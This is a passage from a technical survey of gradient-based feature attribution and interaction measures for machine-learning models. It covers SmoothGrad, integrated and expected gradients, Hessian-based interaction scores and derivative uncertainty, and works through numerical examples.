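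The SmoothGrad paper judged its results by eye on a sample of 200 images, since nobody knows what the correct map is. It also concedes that the scattered pixels might really matter to the network, in which case smoothing hides their effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that when the derivatives keep their signs, SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of the model's average output over noisy inputs. Averaging absolute values instead does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. This is the same difference as between AED and EAD, but near a single input. The smoothed gradient seems better for studying changes of about size σ, and the plain gradient for much smaller changes.

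The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, for example to values darker than black. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), these out-of-range inputs add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging nearby slopes does not help when the function is flat all around the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

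f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, and so is gradient times input. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives about 0.02, because only about 2% of the noisy copies fall below 1. But the output is 1 instead of 0 only because x is large. Such functions are said to saturate, and they are common inside neural networks.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, compares the input x with a chosen baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance:

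IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the points on the line are 2α. The slope is 1 while α is below 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Four evenly spaced points at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 have slopes 1, 1, 0 and 0, which also average to 1/2. For deep networks, Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

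With a single predictor, integrated gradients always equals f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. With several predictors, it divides that difference among them, and the shares always add up to the difference, a property called completeness. At (1, 3), with the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, 3α). The slope in x1 is 2 + 3α, which averages 3.5, and the slope in x2 is α, which averages 0.5. Multiplying these averages by the distances 1 and 3 gives shares of 3.5 and 1.5.

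| Point | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 0.5) | 3 |
| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 3) | (5, 1) | (5, 3) | (3.5, 1.5) | 5 |

Integrated gradients splits the term x1·x2 equally between the two predictors because it follows a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If x1 rises first and then x2, x1 gets a share of 2 and x2 gets 1. If x2 rises first, x1 gets 3 and x2 gets 0. The shares add up to 3 on all three paths. Integrated Hessians, a later extension, separates out interactions such as x1·x2.

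Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path as the only one that always treats interchangeable predictors alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the 2017 claims of uniqueness. It supplies four new sets of axioms, each singling out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Such proofs are only as convincing as their axioms. For the function min(x1, x2), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x1. Raising the predictors one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

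### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline can determine how the inputs rank. In the running example at (1, 1), x1 receives the larger share when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 0), the prediction rises from 2 to 3, and x2 receives all of the increase because x1 is 1 at both points.

Explanations that use a baseline of zero can also depend on an arbitrary choice of how to code the inputs. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make the same predictions for handwritten digits, although one reads pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are identical, but gradient times input differs between them. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also differs, because zero means black in one coding and white in the other. If both networks use a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gives the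 same result for both.

But a black baseline has the fault that gradient times input had, as a black pixel is at distance zero from it and receives no share. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing one baseline by averaging over many. Their expected gradients are

EGi(x) = E[(xi − x′i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi],

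where the baseline x′ is a random case from the data and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The shares now add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. For the saturating function at x = 2, with baselines spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average output is 0.75 and the share is 0.25. The share is smaller than before because an input of 2 is less remarkable when half of the baselines already give the maximum output.

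Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic data with correlated predictors. They used 18 metrics, which measure how the model responds when the predictors that an attribution ranks highest are kept or removed. Expected gradients came first on 17, usually by a small margin. On one typical metric, the method scored 3.73, compared with 3.67 for integrated gradients, 0.10 for plain gradients and 0.03 for random scores.

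Plain gradients probably scored poorly mostly because of their signs. On the corresponding metric that ignores signs, the four scores were 0.91, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.59. The sign of a slope shows whether increasing the predictor would raise or lower the prediction, not whether its present value raises it. Expected gradients have since found other uses. For example, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) uses them to examine which predictors make a diagnosis uncertain.

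### Adding one function to every class score

All these methods need an output to differentiate, and for classifiers the usual choice is the class score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the gradient of a single score can be almost anything. The standard conversion from scores to probabilities, the softmax, is pi = exp(Si) / Σj exp(Sj). Add the same function g(x) to every class score. Then

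exp(Si + g) / Σj exp(Sj + g) = exp(g)·exp(Si) / (exp(g)·Σj exp(Sj)) = pi,

∇(Si + g) = ∇Si + ∇g.

The probabilities are the same for every input, while the gradient of each score has changed by ∇g, which can be whatever one likes.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the first class the score m from the running example and the second class the score 0. At (1, 1), the first class has probability 0.95 and its score has the gradient (3, 1). Adding −3·x1 + 5·x2 to both scores leaves every probability unchanged but changes the gradient of the first class's score to (0, 6), which makes x1 appear irrelevant.

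*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image network. The paper uses Grad-CAM, a method that applies gradients to the network's internal feature maps instead of the image's pixels. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the scores highlighted the upper left corner of the picture regardless of its content, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

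The added function cancels in any comparison between classes. In the example, the difference between the two scores keeps the gradient (3, 1). Shrikumar and colleagues had already suggested a related correction, which subtracts the average weight across classes in the final layer. Differentiating the probability also removes the added function, but it brings back saturation. At (1, 1) the gradient of the probability is only about (0.14, 0.05), and it shrinks further as the classifier becomes more confident. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images typical of a class, they preferred scores for another reason, which is that a class's probability can rise merely because the other scores fall.

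Although score gradients can be arbitrary, those of ordinary networks often outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by proposing that the scores also define an implicit model of what images in each class look like, and that the gradients look sensible when this model fits real images well. They trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that made the implicit model better or worse. They then deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how well the networks still classified the images.

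Gradients from the networks with better implicit models identified unimportant pixels more reliably, even when the network under test was the original one, whose own gradients did worse. A map can therefore be useful and convincing while reflecting what images look like more than how the classifier computes its output. The penalty designed to improve the implicit model also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

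Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid score gradients. The algebra proves that misleading gradients are possible but does not show that ordinary training produces them, so it does not justify this advice for every network on its own. Still, comparing classes removes the problem with almost no extra work, so there is little reason to rely on a single score. The argument does not apply to regression models, because adding g to their output changes the prediction.

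### What shares cannot tell

Even with completeness, one number per predictor cannot describe a model with interactions. In the running example at (1, 1), setting x1 to zero lowers the prediction by 3, setting x2 to zero lowers it by 1, and setting both to zero lowers it by 3. No two shares can match all three results. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare, which include gradient times input and integrated gradients, can match the effect of removing each possible subset of predictors unless the model behaves linearly.

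*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per predictor, each predictor gets the share it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear, and so is SHAP, a popular method that averages a predictor's effect over the orders in which predictors can be added.

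Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a predictor increases near the present input, and decides from the attribution alone. The user's rule has a specificity, the guaranteed chance of keeping the first answer when it is true, and a sensitivity, the guaranteed chance of switching to the second when that is true. (This is the statistical meaning of sensitivity, unrelated to derivatives.) The theorem states that

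specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin. It holds for any class of models flexible enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions, including neural networks of moderate size.

A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 2. One model is x/2, and another rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. Both outputs change by 1 between baseline and input, so every complete method attributes 1 to x. But near x = 2 the first model is rising and the second is falling. In general, one can choose any behaviour near the input and then adjust the function further away to produce the required total change. The plain derivative distinguishes the two models, since it is 0.5 for the first and −1 for the second at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always be used to detect local dependence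 within a small enough neighbourhood.

To test whether trained networks behave better than the theorem's worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one predictor at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether one could tell from an attribution if raising the predictor raised the output, and if the output depended unusually strongly on the predictor. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

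These results rule out reading an attribution as a prediction of what a small change would do. They count less against reading it as a way to divide a difference in output among the inputs. In the one-dimensional example, the share of 1 is correct because moving from 0 to 2 did raise both outputs by 1. For questions about changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model at many nearby inputs. They calculate that detecting whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, takes about 20,000 runs, assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change.

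Correlated predictors also cause problems for attributions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single predictors fail even for very simple functions when one group of predictors is correlated, and that attributions to groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear predictors can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering all of them). This is mainly because equally good models can rely on different predictors, like the earlier models x1, x2 and 2·x1 − x2, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between models.

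### Which variants are faithful?

A map is faithful if it reflects what the network computes. A convincing appearance is poor evidence of faithfulness because people favour explanations that match their own expectations, as Ancona and colleagues warn. Adebayo and colleagues introduced "sanity checks" in 2018 to test for faithfulness. The model-randomisation check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. If a map barely changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) summarises the checks as showing that visually appealing maps can fail to reflect the model's parameters or its dependence on the data.

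Multiplying the gradient by the input makes a map more likely to fail the check, because the outline of the picture can survive in the product even when the gradient is random. Passing the check proves little, because meaningless noise would also pass if it depended on the weights.

In a removal test, which is stricter, the analyst deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the damaged images are unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the test should measure probabilities or accuracy, because the score-shift argument also applies to changes in scores.

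*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that SmoothGrad did better on images than plain gradients and integrated gradients on all eight measures. In the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies on the object, SmoothGrad scored 0.79, integrated gradients 0.64 and plain gradients 0.56. On one removal test, where lower is better, SmoothGrad scored 5.17, integrated gradients 5.83 and plain gradients 5.91, and the margins of error for integrated and plain gradients overlapped. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to avoid saturation by comparing each neuron's activity with a reference. It came close to SmoothGrad and beat it on one removal test.

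Integrated gradients, the method with the most axioms in its favour, gained little over the plain derivative here. One possible reason is that it can fail when pixels matter only in combination and each one's gradient is small, as *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) warns. In that paper's set-up, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad each took 50 times the computation of a plain gradient.

SmoothGrad's lead is consistent with the near-random results that Bilodeau and colleagues found on images, because they tested what happens when a single pixel changes slightly, while the newer measures score a map on how well it locates the object or a large set of influential pixels. The ranking may not hold for other kinds of data. For example, *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in language models, gradients aimed at the whole predictive distribution beat established gradient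 methods in 10 of 12 settings.

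## How do second derivatives measure interactions between predictors?

At (1, 1) in the running example, the separate effects of setting x1 and x2 to zero do not add up to the effect of setting both to zero. The predictors interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. According to Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, two predictors do not interact if the function is the sum of one part that does not depend on the first predictor and another that does not depend on the second.

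Predictors can interact without being multiplied together. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives the example sin(x1 + x2), which cannot be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2.

### The cross-derivative

The cross-derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 measures how fast the slope in x1 changes as x2 increases. In the running example, the slope in x1 is 2 + x2, so the cross-derivative is 1 everywhere. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives. Its diagonal entries each measure curvature in a single predictor, and both are 0 in this example.

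For a smooth function, two predictors do not interact exactly when their cross-derivative is zero everywhere. If f = g(x1) + h(x2), differentiating with respect to x1 removes h, and differentiating the result with respect to x2 removes the rest. To prove the converse, take a rectangle in which x1 runs from a1 to b1 and x2 from a2 to b2. Integrating the cross-derivative over it gives a double difference:

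f(b1, b2) − f(a1, b2) − f(b1, a2) + f(a1, a2) = ∫∫ ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 dx1 dx2.

The left side is the effect of raising x1 when x2 = b2, minus the same effect when x2 = a2. If the cross-derivative is zero everywhere, then

f(b1, b2) = f(b1, a2) + f(a1, b2) − f(a1, a2).

With a1 and a2 fixed, the right side is a function of b1 plus a function of b2 plus a constant, so f is additive. With more predictors, the same argument applies to two of them while the others stay fixed.

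In the running example, the double difference over the rectangle from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 1, which is the cross-derivative times the area. The double difference requires only model runs, so it also works for binary predictors and random forests.

### One score per pair

Cross-derivatives vary from point to point in most models, so the analyst has to average them, and signs matter as they did for slopes. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, define the expected absolute Hessian (EAH) and the absolute expected Hessian (AEH):

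EAH = E[|∂²f/∂xi∂xj|]

AEH = |E[∂²f/∂xi∂xj]|

AEH and EAH both equal 1 in the running example. For x1²·x2, the cross-derivative is 2·x1. If x1 is standard normal, positive and negative values cancel when averaged, so AEH is 0 while EAH is 1.60.

However, EAH also accumulates noise. Suppose a fitted model contains the spurious term 0.01·sin(10·x1)·sin(10·x2). This term never changes the prediction by more than 0.01, but its cross-derivative ranges from −1 to 1 and its EAH is 0.41. Its AEH is practically 0 because the positive and negative values of the cross-derivative cancel.

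The group expected Hessian (GEH) is a compromise. Cui and colleagues assume that a real interaction usually has the same sign at neighbouring inputs, whereas noise does not depend on location. The analyst sorts the N inputs into M groups of neighbouring points with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Within each group, the analyst averages the cross-derivative with its sign and then takes the absolute value. The score is the average of these absolute values, weighted by group size:

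GEH = Σm (Nm/N) · |Em[∂²f/∂xi∂xj]|,

where Nm is the number of inputs in group m and Em is the average over that group. A single group gives AEH, and one group per input gives EAH. In the table, the predictors are independent standard normal variables and the two groups lie on either side of x1 = 0.

| Term in the model | Cross-derivative | AEH | GEH, two groups | EAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
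| x1²·x2 | 2·x1 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.01·sin(10·x1)·sin(10·x2) | cos(10·x1)·cos(10·x2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

To choose M, Cui and colleagues increase it until the ranking of the pairs stops changing noticeably.

Squaring the cross-derivative before averaging also prevents cancellation. *Crossed-Derivative Based Sensitivity Measures for Interaction Screening* uses a Poincaré inequality to turn this average into an upper bound on the share of the output's variance that involves the interaction. In the running example, the average square is 1 and the total variance is 5, so the bound is 0.2, which equals the share due to x1·x2. Other interaction scores for pairs of predictors include Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, which uses averaged predictions, and R-sens2 by Paananen and colleagues, which applies cross-derivatives to the whole predictive distribution.

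### How well the group score works

Cui and colleagues compute the scores from a Bayesian neural network, alongside a linear regression that models the predictors' separate effects. They repeat the calculation for many draws of the network's weights, which gives each pair a mean score and a standard deviation. They count a pair as interacting if the interval of two standard deviations around the mean excludes zero.

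The simulated data had 8 predictors, 20,000 training cases, and real interactions in 7 of the 28 possible pairs. On average, GEH with 11 groups could identify the real interactions in noisier data than three other methods could, and it came close to matching a regression that used the interactions' correct formulas. AEH missed two symmetric interactions because their positive and negative parts cancelled. EAH wrongly flagged all 21 pairs that did not interact.

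Cui and colleagues measured false positives on real data by shuffling the outcome of three datasets 500 times, which removes any real interaction. The table gives the average rate at which each score still flagged an interaction.

| Dataset | AEH | GEH | EAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Bike sharing | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21.0% |
| Energy efficiency | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

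Cui and colleagues call the GEH rates approximately correct for a 95% interval, although the rate for California is almost twice the intended 5%. The rule does not guarantee a 5% rate. All three scores are averages or absolute values that cannot be negative, so the interval reaches zero only if the standard deviation is at least half the mean. The standard deviation of EAH is often smaller than that because the noise in EAH adds up to a stable positive number.

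On the unshuffled data, GEH found plausible interactions. Longitude and latitude interact in predicting house prices, with a score of 0.90 and an interval from 0.24 to 1.56. In predicting bike rentals, the hour interacts with whether it is a working day, because peak hours differ between working and non-working days. AEH cannot detect this interaction.

A further experiment added known interactions to the real outcomes, but tested only the version with one group. That version was best or tied for best on the housing and bike data. On the energy data, which has only about 600 cases, SHAP and a regression with product terms did better. Cui and colleagues blame the difficulty of training a good network on so few cases. Tsang and colleagues similarly worry that current approximations may not make Bayesian networks accurate enough.

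Cui and colleagues also prove that the error in the scores is at most proportional to the model's prediction error if the functions have bounded slopes. This guarantee is only useful when the groups are large. If the frequency of the spurious sine term rises from 10 to 100, its height stays at 0.01 and its slopes are at most 1, but its EAH rises from 0.41 to about 41.

Even an accurate model can contain interactions that the true relationship lacks. Friedman and Popescu trace many of these to correlated predictors. If x1 and x2 are nearly equal in the data and the outcome depends on x1², a model that uses x1·x2 instead predicts almost as well. The model's cross-derivative is 1, although the true value is 0.

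### Networks made of straight pieces

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they do not exist. Second derivatives can therefore miss interactions. For example, the function max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) has a double difference of 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the predictors interact. But its cross-derivative is zero everywhere off the line x1 + x2 = 1, so EAH, AEH and GEH are all zero for continuous data.

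Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, replace each ReLU in the trained network with the smooth SoftPlus function,

(1/β) · log(1 + exp(β·u)),

which approaches ReLU as β grows. The network needs no retraining. With β = 10, the cross-derivative in the example becomes 2.5 on the line but remains practically zero at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A second derivative at a single point can therefore still miss the interaction.

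Their method, Integrated Hessians, solves this by applying integrated gradients twice. Integrated gradients gives each predictor a share of the output, and this share is itself a function of the inputs. A second application divides the share of predictor i among all the predictors. For two different predictors, with input x and baseline x′, the result is

Γij = (xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xi∂xj dα dβ.

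Here α and β are positions between 0 and 1, and this β is unrelated to the one in SoftPlus. In the running example at (1, 3), with the baseline (0, 0), the cross-derivative is 1 and the integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ12 and Γ21 are both 1 · 3 · 1/4 = 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each of the integrated-gradients shares, 3.5 and 1.5, leaves 2.75 for x1 and 0.75 for x2, which Janizek and colleagues call main effects. The two main effects, Γ12 and Γ21 add up to the prediction, 5.

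The name "main effect" is misleading here, because x2 has a main effect of 0.75 even though it has no effect on the prediction when x1 is zero. Integrated Hessians puts only half of the term x1·x2 into the interaction and the other half into the main effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the Shapley–Taylor index, which compares predictions with and without each predictor, as an approximation to Integrated Hessians. But in this example that index gives main effects of 2 and 0 and an interaction of 3, so the two are not interchangeable.

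Integrated Hessians can distinguish cases that plain attributions cannot. For example, the function x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 is 1 when exactly one of two binary predictors is on and 0 otherwise. With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero to both predictors at (1, 1), just as it does at (0, 0). At (1, 1), Integrated Hessians gives two main effects of 0.5 each and two interaction entries of −0.5 each, showing that the negative interaction cancels the positive main effects. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on this pattern and found that the network was flat at all the data points, so the plain Hessian was zero there.

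Integrated Hessians was also tested on outcomes built from 20 interactions among 10 predictors. The test removed the highest-ranked interactions, retrained the network and measured how quickly the error grew. For interactions of the form tanh(xi + xj), the error grew faster with the Integrated Hessians ranking than with any other except that of a sampled Shapley interaction index, which took far more computation. In a language model that rates film reviews, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction in "this movie was not bad".

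The SoftPlus replacement has a weakness, because smoothing every unit separately gives little control over how the output changes. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, instead smooth the network's output by averaging it over normal noise around the input. Averaging the Hessians of noisy copies would not work, since each of them is zero. SmoothHess uses an identity that needs only gradients. If δ is noise with standard deviation σ in each predictor, the cross-derivative of the smoothed output is

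E[δ1 · ∂f(x + δ)/∂x2] / σ².

This quantity is positive if the slope in x2 tends to be larger when the noise raises x1. In the running example, it is exactly 1. For max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) at (0.5, 0.5), it is about 2.8 when σ is 0.1 and 0.56 when σ is 0.5. The strength of an interaction in a ReLU network therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood, so σ should match the size of the changes that matter to the user.

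Torop and colleagues trained a network on the function K·x1·x2, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. At the origin, SmoothHess gave about 2.5, the average of the four values, at all but the smallest noise levels, while the SoftPlus Hessian almost never did.

They also used gradients and Hessians to predict how three image networks respond to small changes. SmoothHess combined with SmoothGrad had the lowest error in all 18 settings. In the hardest setting for class scores, its mean squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.25 for SoftPlus, 0.49 for SmoothGrad alone and 5.0 for the plain gradient. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) describes another approach, which trains a separate model to predict the network's gradients.

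### Interactions depend on the output scale

Even for a smooth model, whether two predictors interact depends on which output the analyst differentiates. Take a logistic model with the score x1 + x2. The score is additive, but the probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−x1 − x2)), and its cross-derivative is

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

At a score of 1, p is 0.73 and the cross-derivative is about −0.09. The probability curve flattens as it approaches 1, so raising x1 reduces the effect of x2 on p. The cross-derivative is zero at a score of 0 and +0.09 at a score of −1.

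A product term in the score does not settle the sign either. If the score is the running example, 2·x1 + x1·x2, its cross-derivative is 1. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, derive the corresponding value for the probability:

p(1 − p) + (2 + x2) · x1 · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

At (1, 1) this is 0.045 − 0.123, or about −0.08. An analyst who read the positive coefficient as the interaction in probability would get the sign wrong. Norton and colleagues cite a review of 72 economics articles that used interaction terms in nonlinear models. The review found that none of the articles interpreted the coefficient correctly.

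A change of scale can also remove an interaction, as *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes. The running example equals x1·(2 + x2). When both factors are positive, its logarithm is log(x1) + log(2 + x2), which is additive. No increasing transformation can remove the interaction over the whole population, because the slope in x1 changes from positive to negative when x2 falls below −2, and an increasing transformation can change the size of a slope but not its sign.

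Estimating how many extra cases of a disease two risk factors cause together requires second derivatives of the probability, while checking the form of a fitted logistic model requires those of the score. Srinivas and Fleuret's argument against relying on a single class score also applies to interactions. If a class score is 2·x1 + x1·x2, adding −x1·x2 to every class score removes the interaction from it without changing any probability.

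### The cost of all pairs

With d predictors there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 for 8 predictors and 124,750 for 500. One backward pass gives the gradient, and differentiating each of its entries gives one row of the Hessian, so the full Hessian takes about d further passes. Cui and colleagues' method takes on the order of K·d passes for K draws of the weights. Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives at many points along the path, usually fewer than 300. It was slower than most competing methods with few predictors but faster with many. Janizek and colleagues estimated that the sampled Shapley index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 cases with 500 predictors.

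Storage also grows with the square of d. According to Torop and colleagues, the Hessian for a typical photograph in ImageNet, a large image collection, has about 10¹⁰ entries, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. They suggest estimating only its dominant directions. There are even more possible interactions among three predictors, about 20.7 million for 500 predictors. *H-Sets* (2026) therefore uses the Hessian only to detect interacting pairs in images.

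Testing so many pairs also produces false positives. If none of the 124,750 pairs interacted, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 6,200 of them. Friedman and Popescu reduce the number of tests by considering only predictors that matter to the model overall. But the score used to select these predictors must not let positive and negative values cancel, as AED does for x2 in the running example.

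## How certain is the derivative itself?

Most of the derivatives so far came from a single fitted function, but limited data leave that function uncertain. Uncertainty can enter a sensitivity analysis in three ways. The running example shows all three at (0, 1), where the derivative of the mean with respect to x2 is zero.

- The derivative can have a distribution. For a fixed θ the expected outcome is 2·x1 + x1·x2 + θ·x2, so its slope in x2 is x1 + θ. At (0, 1) this slope is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.
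- The analyst can differentiate the uncertainty. The predictive variance is 1 + x2², and its derivative with respect to x2 is 2·x2, which equals 2 at this point.
- The analyst can differentiate the whole predictive distribution, counting shifts in both its mean and its spread, as R-sens does.

The distribution over the derivative shows whether the data determine the sign of a slope. At (0, 1), the slope in x2 is as likely to be negative as positive, so the data do not determine its sign. At (1, 3), the slope has mean 1 and is positive with probability 0.84. This uncertainty is purely epistemic because the noise ε does not depend on x2 and therefore does not contribute to the derivative.

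### The derivative of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Its covariance function k(x, x′) determines how closely the function's values at x and x′ are related. A slope is the limit of the difference between two values divided by the distance between their inputs. Because the difference between two jointly normal values is normal, the slope is also normal if k is smooth enough.

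Suppose the process has mean zero before any data arrive, the analyst has observed the values y at the inputs X, and K is the covariance matrix of those observations. With one predictor, the slope at x then has

mean = ∂k(x, X)/∂x · K⁻¹ · y

variance = ∂²k(x, x′)/∂x∂x′ (at x′ = x) − ∂k(x, X)/∂x · K⁻¹ · ∂k(X, x)/∂x.

*Active Learning for Derivative-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis with Gaussian Processes* (Belakaria, Letham and colleagues, 2024) points out that these formulas need only observations of the function, not of its slope. They also add little computation, because the prediction already requires K⁻¹.

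The smallest case has the squared-exponential covariance k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and one noise-free observation, y = 1 at x = 0. Here K is 1, and the covariance between f(x) and the observation is exp(−x²/2), with derivative −x·exp(−x²/2). At x = 1 this derivative is −0.61. The slope there has mean −0.61, variance 1 − 0.61² = 0.63 and standard deviation 0.80, so the probability that the slope is negative is about 0.78. The negative mean comes as much from the model as from the data, because the posterior mean returns to the prior mean of zero away from the observation.

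The slope of the predictive variance is a different quantity. Paananen and colleagues give the general formula for it. Here the variance of f(x) is 1 − exp(−x²), and its derivative at x = 1 is 0.74. The derivative is positive because the prediction becomes less certain further from the observation.

| x | Mean slope | Standard deviation of slope | Probability that slope is negative | Slope of predictive variance |
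|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.61 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 2 | −0.27 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

The observation at x = 0 fixes the function's value there but gives no information about its slope. A second noise-free observation at x = 0.1 would cut the standard deviation of the slope at 0 from 1 to 0.07, whereas one at x = 2 would cut it only to 0.96. Belakaria and colleagues use this to plan experiments, choosing each new input to reduce uncertainty about the slopes, which often means a point next to an existing one. In tests that started from five random inputs and added 30 more, their method estimated derivative-based global measures more accurately than evenly spread inputs or methods designed to learn the function's values.

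With several predictors, the entries of the gradient are jointly normal and usually correlated. Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2026), in *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, criticise the earlier method for treating the entries as independent. For example, when two predictors are nearly equal in the data, reporting only a wide interval for each slope would hide how precisely the data determine the sum of the two slopes. Covariances between explanations also provide one way to attribute a prediction's variance to its predictors.

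*Integrated Gradient attribution for Gaussian Processes with non-Gaussian likelihoods* (2022) shows that other gradient-based explanations inherit a distribution in the same way. In the one-observation case, the integrated-gradients attribution to x from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1 is f(1) − f(0). Since f(0) is known to be 1, the attribution is normal with mean −0.39 and standard deviation 0.80.

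### Sampled networks and ensembles

A neural network has no such formula, but the analyst can sample gradients instead. In a Bayesian network, each draw of the weights from the posterior gives one ordinary network, which has one gradient at the input. Many draws give a distribution of gradients. In the running example, five draws of θ might be −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.4. At (0, 1) these are also the five slopes in x2, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.98. Differentiating the averaged prediction would give the mean slope but not the spread.

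For images, the analyst has to condense many maps into one. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) proposes taking their average, union or intersection. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) takes a percentile of the sampled relevance values, and the choice of percentile makes the map more cautious or more risky.

An ensemble replaces posterior draws with separately trained networks. If only the random seed varies between training runs, the ensemble's spread can miss the uncertainty from limited data. Ordinary least-squares regression is an extreme case, because every run on the same data gives the same coefficients, however uncertain they are. Retraining on resampled data, known as the bootstrap, does reflect that uncertainty.

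### Taking absolute values too early

Rankings need unsigned scores, so it is tempting to take the absolute value of the slope in each sampled model and then average. But if a coefficient has the distribution N(0, s²), its average absolute value is

s·√(2/π) ≈ 0.80·s,

although its mean is zero. The score then measures ignorance as well as steepness. A predictor whose slope is N(0, 1) scores 0.80 and outranks one whose slope is almost certainly close to 0.5.

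This effect helps explain the false interactions that Cui and colleagues found with the expected absolute Hessian. Suppose the cross-derivative at each input is pure noise with standard deviation s, independent between inputs. The average absolute value then has a mean of 0.80·s regardless of the number of inputs, while its standard deviation across sampled networks is 0.60·s divided by the square root of that number. With three or more inputs, the interval of two standard deviations around the mean excludes zero.

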